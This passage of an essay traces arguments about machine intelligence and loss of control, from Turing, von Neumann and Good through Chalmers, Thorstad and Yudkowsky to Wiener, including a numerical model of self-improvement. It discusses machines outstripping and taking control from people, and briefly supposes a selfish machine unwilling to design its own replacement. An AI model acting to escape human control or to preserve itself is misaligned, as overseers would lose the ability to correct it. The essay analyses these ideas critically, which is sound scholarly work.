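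4. **Two keys.** A teacher has one key for pleasure and another for pain, and these tell the machine which outcomes are good. In time it also learns to seek or avoid things that have regularly gone with one key or the other.
5. **A random element.** A tape of random 0s and 1s enters into the machine's choices, so its experience does not completely determine what it does.

Suppose the experimenter uses the tape to override the machine at ten points, choosing one of two options each time. An unguided machine has a one-in-two chance of making the same choice at each point, so its chance of matching all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. About one unguided machine in 1,024 would therefore develop as far as the guided one. Turing warned that this estimate could not be very accurate, since "degree of development" is a subjective idea and the guided machine might also be lucky in its other choices.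 Among 1,024 unguided machines, there is about a 63% chance that at least one matches all ten choices. With twenty imposed choices, the odds against a machine matching them all by chance rise to about a million to one.

The sum shows why Turing expected teaching to be much faster than evolution. In 1950 he had likened changes in the machine to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection, and hoped that an intelligent experimenter could speed up the process. Ten good decisions by a teacher achieve as much as building a thousand machines and keeping the best. However, the teacher has to know which decisions are good. The teacher's knowledge may be enough to bring a machine up to the teacher's level, but it does not explain how the machine would surpass the teacher.

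Turing also saw that a machine could not learn much from reward and punishment alone. If a teacher has no other way to communicate, he wrote in 1950, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. The machine would also need to learn through language.

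Seventy years later, this part of the argument looks strong. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, judges that transformers, the neural networks behind current chatbots, can pass Turing's test in roughly the way he wanted, with a fairly simple structure whose abilities grow through learning. They learn much less efficiently than the child Turing had in mind and use far more power.

Learning also changes what a designer can promise. Hartree had quoted Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what we know how to order it to perform. Turing agreed that this described how people used computers in 1951, but thought people could use them differently. A machine does what people order, he said, but they need not know what their orders will lead to, any more than a gardener needs to understand germination. He even thought success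 required some ignorance of the result, because arranging a machine's experiences to build up a structure somebody had already planned would be "a gross form of cheating", almost like putting a man inside. He thought we should be pleased when a machine surprises us, as a teacher is pleased with a pupil, although a teacher usually has less to fear from the pupil.

### The step from ability to control

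Towards the end of the *Heretical Theory*, Turing asked his listeners to assume for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible, and to consider the consequences of building them. What follows takes only a few sentences. Set out as premises, it goes:

1. Machines can learn from experience.
2. They do not die.
3. They can converse with one another and so sharpen their wits.
4. Therefore, once they have started, they will soon outstrip people.
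5. Therefore, at some stage, we should expect them to take control.

The second premise concerns the knowledge lost when people die. Turing had noted in his 1948 report that a person's education takes twenty years or more, and most of what it produces dies with the person. A machine could keep accumulating knowledge. This gives machines more time, but it does not make them faster.

The third premise fills the gap that teaching leaves, because machines that learn from one another do not need a teacher who knows more than they do. But people also sharpen their wits on one another, and have done so for thousands of years without any sudden leap in their powers. For step 4 to follow, machines must do it much faster or better than people, and Turing gave no reason in the talk to think that they would. He came closest in the 1950 paper, where he compared minds to atomic piles. An idea put into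 most minds dies away, like a neutron entering a pile that is too small, but in a pile above the critical size the disturbance keeps growing. He thought that some human minds might be above the critical size, and wondered whether a machine could be. The comparison suggests how thinking might take off, but it includes no estimate of the critical size.

Turing stated no support for step 5. He wrote "therefore" and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*. But greater ability often doesn't bring greater power. Governments employ physicists who are cleverer than the ministers, yet the ministers remain in charge. Like Butler's argument, Turing's is missing the premise that the more able kind ends up with the power, either because the machines would take it or because people would give it to them.

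Turing expected the machines to take control "in the way that is mentioned" by Butler, so perhaps he meant to borrow Butler's reasons, which were competition and growing dependence. His 1947 lecture suggests a similar reason. If machines take over each job as it becomes routine, including planning their instructions, fewer and fewer people will be in a position to direct them. In the *Heretical Theory*, Turing said that intellectuals who feared for their jobs were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". This hints at another reason, since people who can barely understand a machine are badly placed to correct it. Any of these reasons would make step 5 more plausible, but Turing did not connect them to it, so an argument that includes them is stronger than the one he gave.

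In the May talk, Turing left the question of control open, allowing that people might keep it by cutting the power at the right moments. They would still be humbled, because they could no longer believe they were the cleverest things around. That may or may not be a real harm. Turing had suggested in 1950 that we like to believe man is superior because this means he cannot lose "his commanding position", and Turing seems to have had little sympathy for the belief.

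Turing compared the danger that machines might supersede us to the possibility that pigs or rats might. He said that hardly anyone disputes this could happen in theory, but we no longer worry about it because we have lived with pigs and rats for so long without their getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, and he called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

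This seems slightly at odds with his claim that the machines would soon outstrip us. Most likely, he meant that the machine thinking method might take a long time to arrive, but that the rest would happen quickly once it had started. His estimates of when it would start also varied. In May 1951 he thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so well that it would be extremely hard to tell from a man. The following January he discussed the subject on the BBC with Jefferson, Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in a conversation later published as *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). He said then that it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to have a chance if no questions were barred. If Gonçalves is right that machines could pass by 2024, this second estimate was nearly thirty years too late.

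### Was he joking?

People have wondered since 1949 how seriously Turing meant such remarks. Two weeks after his remark about sonnets, the *British Medical Journal* wrote in an editorial that "probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously". Later scholars have disagreed about how serious he was in his 1951 talks.

Jack Copeland made the most dismissive comment in his 2004 edition of Turing's papers, where he described the closing vision of the *Heretical Theory* as "now hackneyed" and added, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." Gonçalves takes Copeland to be reading the passage as childish comedy. Copeland could also have meant only that the prediction sounds like a comic strip, which would leave open whether Turing believed it.

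Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, argued that Turing was making fun of people who feared runaway machines, though his "gentle mockery" also had a serious point. She noticed that he seemed almost to welcome the humiliation of being surpassed. Newspapers had been printing stories about monsters in control for five years by then, so his audience would have known what he was mocking. Her case partly depends on how she arranges the quotations. She presents the line about the pig and the rat as his dry answer to the outcry over his interview with *The Times*, but he delivered it nearly two years later.

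*Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* has a similar problem. It treats the citation of *Erewhon* as a signal that the line about the pig and the rat was ironic, but the citation comes from one talk and the line from the other. It also reports that Turing thought the prospect "remote", but omits the rest of his sentence, where he added "but not astronomically remote" and said that it "is certainly something which can give us anxiety". The article concludes that nobody needs to start planning yet for a disastrous future or a blissful one. Turing's full sentence supports that conclusion much less than the shortened quotation does.

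Gonçalves thinks Turing aimed his irony at intellectuals who guarded their position by insisting that machines could never do their kind of work. There is good evidence for this in Turing's criticism of the "masters" in 1947, intellectuals with "more to lose" in 1948, and intellectuals "afraid of being put out of a job" in 1951. Gonçalves also thinks the satire was hopeful. He imagines individuals, rather than states or large companies, raising Turing's child machines, which would help spread power more evenly.

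The hopeful part is harder to find in the texts. Turing did object to automation that would replace only the servants and spare the masters, and Newman remembered him imagining proud owners repeating the funny things their machines had said. But neither 1951 talk contains a plan for sharing out power. In them he said that we should be humbled "as a species" and that machines would outstrip "our feeble powers", phrases that apply to people in general and not just to intellectuals. If machines took control from the intellectuals, they would presumably take it from everyone else too. Gonçalves concedes that power over machine intelligence now seems to be becoming concentrated in a few hands.

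The famous lines in the May talk come after Turing had finished with what he called the rational arguments and moved on to the irrational ones. Many people opposed the idea of a thinking machine, he said, simply because they did not like it, and the question "and then where should we be?" belongs to his list of what made the idea unpleasant. So he was at least partly describing other people's fears. But he was speaking for himself when he gave the danger a timescale, and he did so again a moment later. He said that speakers on this subject usually offer some comfort by naming a human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate. He could not offer that comfort, "for I believe that no such bounds can be set".

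Recordings of Turing's voice might have helped show how serious he was, but according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* none survive. His friends' memories suggest that he could joke about something and still mean it. The logician Robin Gandy recalled Turing reading him parts of the 1950 paper aloud, always with a smile and sometimes with a giggle, but he also described the paper as propaganda, meant to persuade people to take the intelligence of computers seriously. Another friend from Cambridge, the mathematician Denis Williams, said that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled".

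Turing was almost certainly serious about machines' ability. He defended the claim for years, in a technical report and a philosophy journal as well as on the radio, and he worked on the machines himself. His prediction about control, however, is a single sentence that rests on an assumption made for the sake of argument, and its only authority is a satirical novel. He probably thought it a fair guess about what would happen if the machines ever came, but it is poor evidence that he was afraid of them. The only restraint he urged on engineers in the May talk was that they should not put much effort into giving machines a human shape, because the results would be unpleasant, like artificial flowers.

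## The intelligence explosion

Turing expected thinking machines to surpass people soon after they got started, but he didn't explain why it would happen soon. The usual reason given since then is that machines could design better machines. If each machine is a better designer than the last, each improvement helps produce the next, and machines could go from slightly cleverer than people to far cleverer before anyone had time to respond. Whether this would happen depends mostly on how quickly machines improve at design compared with how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

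### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann came to the subject by asking whether a machine can make anything as complicated as itself. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a talk he gave in September 1948, he explained why this seems impossible. A machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it, plus the equipment to read the description and do the building. So each generation of machines should be simpler than the one that built it. Yet animals reproduce without getting simpler, and over long periods evolution has produced more complicated animals from simpler ones.

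His answer was a design for a machine that copies itself. It sits in a reservoir of loose parts, of about a dozen kinds, and has three components:

1. A constructor builds whatever machine a set of instructions describes.
2. A copier duplicates the instructions.
3. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, puts the copied instructions into the new machine and sets it loose.

If this machine receives instructions that describe its own three components, it builds a complete copy of itself, including the instructions. The process avoids circularity because the components exist before anyone writes their description. If the instructions also describe an extra device, the machine builds that too. A random change to the device's description alters the device without stopping the machine from reproducing.

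Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain level of complexity can only make simpler machines, while those above it can make their equals or even their superiors. He developed this theory in five lectures at the University of Illinois, which *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* dates to 1949. In them he guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, and thought that above it the process of machines making machines could become explosive.

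Von Neumann's machine could build a machine better than itself if it received the design, which answers the objection that no machine can do so. But a more complicated machine needs longer instructions, and von Neumann's machine had no way to devise them. In nature, random mutation and natural selection produce such instructions very slowly.

### Good's argument

In his 1959 report, I. J. Good wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought that whether this led to Utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

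In his 1962 essay, Good explained why he expected the last stretch to be short. Evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby, but only about a million of those years involved anything in human form. Good inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but a further small percentage increase in cost would be enough to match the baby Newton. By "explosive" he meant only that science would develop far faster than it ever had, not that intelligence would become infinite.

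He also considered how the explosion might fail. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, in which case he would let it improve itself, for example by becoming larger. A brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can be too large. And machines might have a ceiling. They would then be "fantastically useful" for finding information, and they would translate languages and write poetry at great speed, but gifted people would find most of the work uninspired. If so, the main hope of an explosion would lie in specially bred human geniuses, who might then get the machines past their ceiling. Good thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, though he did not say how he arrived at the odds. An associate editor of the book added a note that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would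 take a very long time over them. (The editor's example was psychical research.)

The 1965 paper contains the version that everyone quotes. Good opened it with a claim about urgency: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." His argument starts from his definition of such a machine, which must "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and runs:

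1. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. Thus the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

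The first two steps follow from the definition, but the third does not. If the machine needed forty years to design a successor that was 1% better, it would still have designed a better machine, but there would be no explosion. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which assumes that the improvements would come quickly, and he did not defend that assumption in the passage.

Later writers often leave out the proviso about docility. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, both end the quotation just before it. The shortened passage seems to promise that people can stop inventing things, but Good made this depend on a condition that nothing in the argument supports. The condition is also rather odd, because people are supposed to learn how to control the machine by asking it, so it must be obedient and honest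 before they know how to make it so. Good may have meant that a docile machine could tell us how to keep its successors docile. That would help a great deal, but someone would still have to build the docile one.

The opening claim about survival, by contrast, is a reason to hurry. If people will perish without the machine, delay is dangerous, and it may be worth switching on a machine whose docility is in doubt. The argument for an explosion does not support the survival claim, since it concerns what the machine would do, not what would happen to people without it. Good seems to have believed both that we need the machine soon and that we might not be able to control it.

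### Self-improving programs and shrinking time scales

Good's machine had to beat every human at everything before it set off the explosion. In September 1966, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described a less demanding condition. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage, in which he wrote that a program could improve itself substantially if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. It could then work on improving itself as it would on any other problem. Minsky saw no inherent reason why a machine could not do this. Programs at the time could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, which puts them below something like von Neumann's threshold. He wrote that once programs had a genuine capacity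 for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

Such a program could start out much less clever than a person, but it has to recognise improvements, and this is far easier in some fields than in others. A checkers program can play its new version against its old one and count the wins. It is much harder to check whether a new version gives wiser advice.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) concentrated on the speed of the change, which he compared to the rise of humankind. Animals can often adapt no faster than natural selection works, because new designs have to be tried out in the world. People can imagine what would happen, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as great a break with the human past as the rise of humankind was with the animal past, and would create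 more intelligent machines "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century.

The comparison makes a sudden change of pace easier to believe, since one has happened before. But people still have to test most of what they imagine. A chemist who thinks of a new drug in an afternoon may need ten years to find out whether it works, and thinking faster would not make the patients respond sooner.

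Vinge distinguished a faster mind from a better one. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever arrive at a human insight, and evidently doubted it. If he was wrong about the singularity, he wrote, improvements in hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". Hardware did not level off on that schedule. Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, although many forecasters think this growth is ending or has already ended.

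### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, restated the argument to show critics which claims they had to deny. He uses "AI" to mean an artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" to mean one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. People will build AI before long.
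2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to create them. The conclusion is much more cautious than Vinge's, because AI++ could arrive decades after AI+ and the argument would still be sound.

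Chalmers gives two main arguments that there will be AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy what it does. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. A critic can reply that evolution may have needed enormous luck. Other critics, such as the philosopher John Searle, hold that a perfect imitation of a brain might still understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

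In 2010, Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. The premise looks much stronger now. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that one of its Claude models could manage tasks of at least 16 hours in tests by the non-profit METR, which was near the upper end of what METR could measure.

The early forecasts were far too optimistic about dates. In 1962 Good guessed that it would all happen in 1978. In 1965 he wrote, in a sentence that Vinge quotes, that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, and no machine in 2026 far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended.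 Good did better on how the machine would work, since he expected it to have "vast artificial neural circuitry". His missed dates are good evidence that people are bad at predicting when such a machine will arrive. They are weak evidence about what it would do next, because the machine that was supposed to start the explosion has never existed.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, he points out, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Nor is copying a brain, since a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. But if a machine learns, engineers can improve the way it learns or train it for longer. Someone who denies that this could take AI past human level would have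 to think that human ability happens to lie at or near the limit of what people can build. There is little reason to think so, and chess programs kept improving long after they could beat every human. A machine that only imitated people might get stuck near their level, but one that can check its own answers, as a chess program can, need not.

The main dispute is about the step from AI+ to AI++. Suppose that people build a machine that is more intelligent than they are by some amount. It is a better designer than they are, so it can build a machine that exceeds it by at least the same amount, and so on until the machines are vastly more intelligent than people. This argument requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admits that the thesis might fail. For instance,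 a 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains would compound to only about 21%, so the machines would keep improving forever without becoming much better than the first one.

### A numerical model

A simple model shows how much depends on the difficulty of each redesign. Suppose that each generation of machines is 1.5 times as able as the last, and that the first redesign takes 24 months. The time for any later redesign is the difficulty of the job divided by the ability of the machine that does it. If each redesign is *d* times as hard as the one before, the *n*th redesign takes

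24 × (*d* / 1.5)ⁿ⁻¹ months.

If redesigns get no harder (*d* = 1), they take 24 months, then 16, then 10.7, and so on. The total stays below 24 / (1 − 2/3) = 72 months, so every generation arrives within six years of the start, however many there are. If each redesign is 1.5 times as hard as the last, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra ability, and every redesign takes 24 months. If each is 1.8 times as hard, each takes 1.2 times as long as the one before.

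| Redesigns completed | Ability (start = 1) | Years if no harder | Years if 1.5 times harder each time | Years if 1.8 times harder each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 58 | 5.9 | 20 | 52 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 6.0 | 40 | 373 |

With *d* at 1.5, ability grows exponentially, which is fast, but people would still have decades of warning. With *d* at 1.8, ability still grows without limit, roughly in proportion to time raised to the power 2.2, but the twentieth redesign would not be finished for almost four centuries.

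In the model, redesigns can also come faster and faster even as they get harder. If each is 1.3 times as hard as the last, each takes about 13% less time, and all of them fit within 15 years. Ruling out an explosion therefore requires showing that improvements get harder to find at least as fast as the machines get better at finding them.

No real machine could go through infinitely many generations in six years. Chalmers makes a similar calculation, in which machines double their speed every two years of their own working time, and intelligence and speed both become infinite within four years. He adds that this is physically impossible. The explosion would stop at the physical limits, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them.

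### Diminishing returns

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that improvements will get harder too fast for an intelligence explosion to occur. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and companies had to spend vastly more on it to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad thinks that using machines as the researchers would not make the remaining improvements any easier to find.

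These figures are good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but the chip figures also show how much an industry can still gain. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, while the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold. If the chips had been doing the research, and their ability had grown only as the fifth root of the number of transistors, it would have risen about twenty-fold, slightly more than the difficulty did. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly ability grows with computing power, and Thorstad doubts that it grows this fast.

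Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had observed that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both replies seem right, and they leave the thesis with little support, but they do not show that it is false.

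Thorstad argues more generally that a long period of accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. He cites a well-known 1960 model which projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead. This is a fair warning to anyone who extrapolates from a trend, but taking precautions against an explosion requires much less evidence than predicting one.

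Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, treats the question as one about returns on investment. If a mind spends its effort on improving itself, how much more effort does it get back? He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut it down. A small share of those neutrons were released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had multiplied by the same factor on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. So a system can look manageable even when a slight change in one number would make it impossible to control. Turing had compared minds to atomic piles in 1950, but Yudkowsky stresses that, because uranium is not intelligent, he is not arguing from the analogy.

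He describes three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", the returns on self-improvement are so poor that it dies out. For example, if the return is the logarithm of the work invested, a machine that invests 1,000 units of work gets back about 6.9, and reinvesting those gains adds less than 0.01. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and people have some chance to react. In an "intelligence explosion", one system improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

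Yudkowsky's argument for the explosion resembles Good's argument about the lizard. He argues that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder along the way. People have also never been able to use their inventions to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make comparable changes to itself. He calls the evolutionary part "incredibly oversimplified", and it covers intelligence only up to the human level. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example therefore applies here too, because returns that held up to that level may diminish beyond it.

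### Bottlenecks, computing power and experiments

Thorstad points out that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If people can speed up nine-tenths of a job without limit but can't speed up the other tenth, the whole job gets at most ten times faster. He expects several such bottlenecks. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and machines are unlikely to make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

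This argument is strong against an infinite explosion but much weaker against a finite one that is still fast enough to be alarming. Suppose that a tenth of the 24-month redesign in the model above can never be sped up, and that redesigns otherwise get no harder. Every redesign then takes at least 2.4 months, so growth settles to a steady rate, but ability still multiplies by about 7.6 every year. Yudkowsky adds that a clever system would look for ways around a bottleneck, as a business does when a supplier fails.

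A software-only explosion would avoid many of the physical delays, because machines would improve algorithms and training methods and run the results on existing chips. For progress to accelerate, software that is twice as good would have to produce the next doubling in less time than the last one took, with the same stock of chips. But AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use chips. If a million artificial researchers shared one computer, they would spend most of their time waiting to use it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's most extreme scenario as full self-improvement at a pace limited only by computing power, but that limit could still be severe.

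*Rebooting the singularity*, which is half philosophy and half empirical work, defends the idea of a singularity against recent philosophical critics. It defines a singularity as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. Thorstad attacks the much stronger claim that machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The two conclusions are compatible, and a great deal could happen to people if both were true.

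### What is supposed to explode

The argument supposes that intelligence can double, but "intelligence" is a vague word. Some critics say that it is not one thing, and that it makes no sense to compare systems as different as people and computers by a single number. Chalmers answers that the argument does not depend on a general notion of intelligence. It needs one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, so that better programmers can create programs that are better programmers still. It also needs a link between this capacity and another that people care about, such as the ability to do science or to take over the world. If programming ability explodes, any capacity closely enough linked to it will explode too.

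This is a good answer, and it narrows the conclusion, because each link between abilities needs its own evidence. Programming ability is probably closely related to the ability to find flaws in software, but perhaps only weakly related to wisdom or happiness. An explosion could therefore produce a machine that is superhuman at research but mediocre at judging what the research is for.

Whether there is an explosion can also depend on the choice of measure. Thorstad argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, citing chess and Go ratings among his examples. But the Elo ratings used in these games are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither scale is more correct, so it is better to measure something that matters in itself,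 such as how much research gets done in a month.

Thorstad invited his opponents to name a performance measure that shows consistent exponential growth. One candidate now is the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that METR found this length doubling every seven months, and later about every four. In March 2024, the best Claude model could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes.

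### AI research by AI

Until recently, nobody could check whether machines would help to design machines. By 2026 they were doing so, and two of the leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, published accounts of how they used AI in their own research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the new code in its production software. AI also got much better at reproducing the results of published papers, a basic research skill. Anthropic reports that, on a test that supplied the code and data, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. The company cautions that public tests like this cannot measure how much AI speeds up the development of AI.

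This is good evidence that machines can do some of the work of designing machines long before they are ultraintelligent. Good imagined that a single superhuman machine would begin the process. Progress so far looks more like Minsky's version, or the early part of Yudkowsky's combustion, in which machines take over the work a piece at a time.

But the share of the work that AI does doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If AI did a quarter of a company's research instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would be only a third faster. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said in its August report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would have without AI.

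Employees' impressions were more dramatic. Tokenfeed's *Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code*, a secondary account, reports that 130 of them estimated, on average, that AI had made them four times as productive, and that Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. These numbers need not conflict, because the work that AI doesn't speed up can become a bottleneck. If AI makes two-thirds of the work four times as fast and the rest no faster, the whole job goes only twice as fast.

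Deciding what to try next may be one of the slow parts of research. The Next Web describes an Anthropic experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If that trend continues, people will slow down less and less of the work.

The number that matters most in the model is how much harder each improvement is than the last, and none of this measures it. One way to estimate it is to check whether equal improvements arrive at shorter and shorter intervals while the number of chips and human researchers stays the same. METR's doubling time fell from seven months to about four, but companies also bought far more chips and hired more people over those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the acceleration came from AI improving AI.

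People could also decide to stop or slow the process, which Chalmers would call a defeater. In September 2026, OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its own research. At the same time, its chief scientist published a warning about the dangers and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

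## Wiener on purposes, speed and the limits of correction

Norbert Wiener thought machines could be dangerous long before they were better than people at designing machines, which Good's intelligence explosion requires. In a lecture at a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959, printed in *Science* the following May, he said that machines already went beyond some of their designers' limits, which could make them both effective and dangerous. He thought a machine only had to be faster and more precise than people at its own task to do this, even if it did not match human intelligence overall.

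Wiener was arguing against a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People concluded from this that machines must always remain under human control, and so dismissed Butler's prediction. Wiener rejected both the belief and the conclusion. He granted that people might eventually be able to understand every part of any machine they could build, but that understanding could come years or even generations after the machine had finished its work, too late to be of use.

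### A program that beat its author

Wiener's main example was a checkers program. The simplest kind of game-playing program scores each legal move using factors such as the pieces it would gain and the mobility it would keep, each multiplied by a fixed weight. It then plays the move with the highest score. A human opponent soon notices its rigid style, and a trick that beats it once will beat it every time.

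A learning program also keeps a record of past games. From time to time it stops playing and works out which weights would have fitted the games it won better than the games it lost. In his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener gave an example in which the weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces could be 10, 3 and 2 instead of 9, 4 and 4. If one move gains a point of command and another gains a point of mobility and two of pieces, the second move wins by 12 to 9 under the old weights, but the first wins by 10 to 7 under the new ones. The program now plays differently, though no person chose the new move or the new weights.

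Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, wrote the program. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than the person who wrote its program. (Wiener's figure was 10 to 20.) The computer started with the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but no information about how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad.

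Wiener pointed out that if Samuel had foreseen all of his checkers program's new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it, but it beat him fairly consistently for a while. Samuel was no checkers expert, and with a little more instruction and practice he could win again.

Wiener thought such machines had escaped from "the completely effective control" of their makers. This is true in the sense that Samuel couldn't predict what the program would play, and the program is good evidence that a machine can do things its author doesn't foresee. But Samuel could switch it off whenever he liked, and losing did him no harm, so it is no evidence that a machine's author can't stop it.

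Wiener also did not think that machines were close to people in general intelligence. He distinguished several levels of decision in a game: the next move, the strategy behind it, the considerations behind the strategy, and how far back past games are still worth learning from. Machines had mastered only the lowest level and were starting on the next. He expected the brain to remain better at one or more of these levels for a long time. Even at checkers, the learning machines were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, because most used the same strategy at the end of the game as in the middle.

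### Understanding that comes too late

Control takes information as well as power, and Wiener explained the difference with two medical conditions. A paralysed patient cannot move, while a patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he cannot feel the position of his body. People who run a machine that handles data faster than they can are like the patient with ataxia. They can turn it off, but they may not know when to do so until it is too late.

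Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose program aims at maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of unsellable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it can sell. If the owner takes six months to notice, he has about 1.8 million surplus bottles, even though the off switch worked the whole time. The surplus keeps growing while he works out what is wrong and decides what to do. A machine that works a thousand times faster does a thousand times as much damage in the same delay.

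One remedy is an automatic safeguard, such as a switch that stops the factory when the warehouse is full. Wiener discussed "failsafe" devices of this kind in his 1964 book. He thought they were useful against dangers people already understood, but of very little value against dangers nobody had recognised. The warehouse switch would save the owner only if someone had foreseen the problem of unsold bottles. Wiener also wrote that he would hate to be in a self-steering car on its first trial without a handle for taking over if it drove at a tree. The handle would help only if he saw the tree in time to use it.

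Wiener thought there could be trouble whenever two partners work at very different speeds, whichever of them is faster. Science develops so slowly that fifty years are like a day in a person's life, so scientists are the faster partner and can see only a little of where science is going. He therefore called it naive to assume that the faster people rush to use their new powers, the better.

### Getting what one asked for

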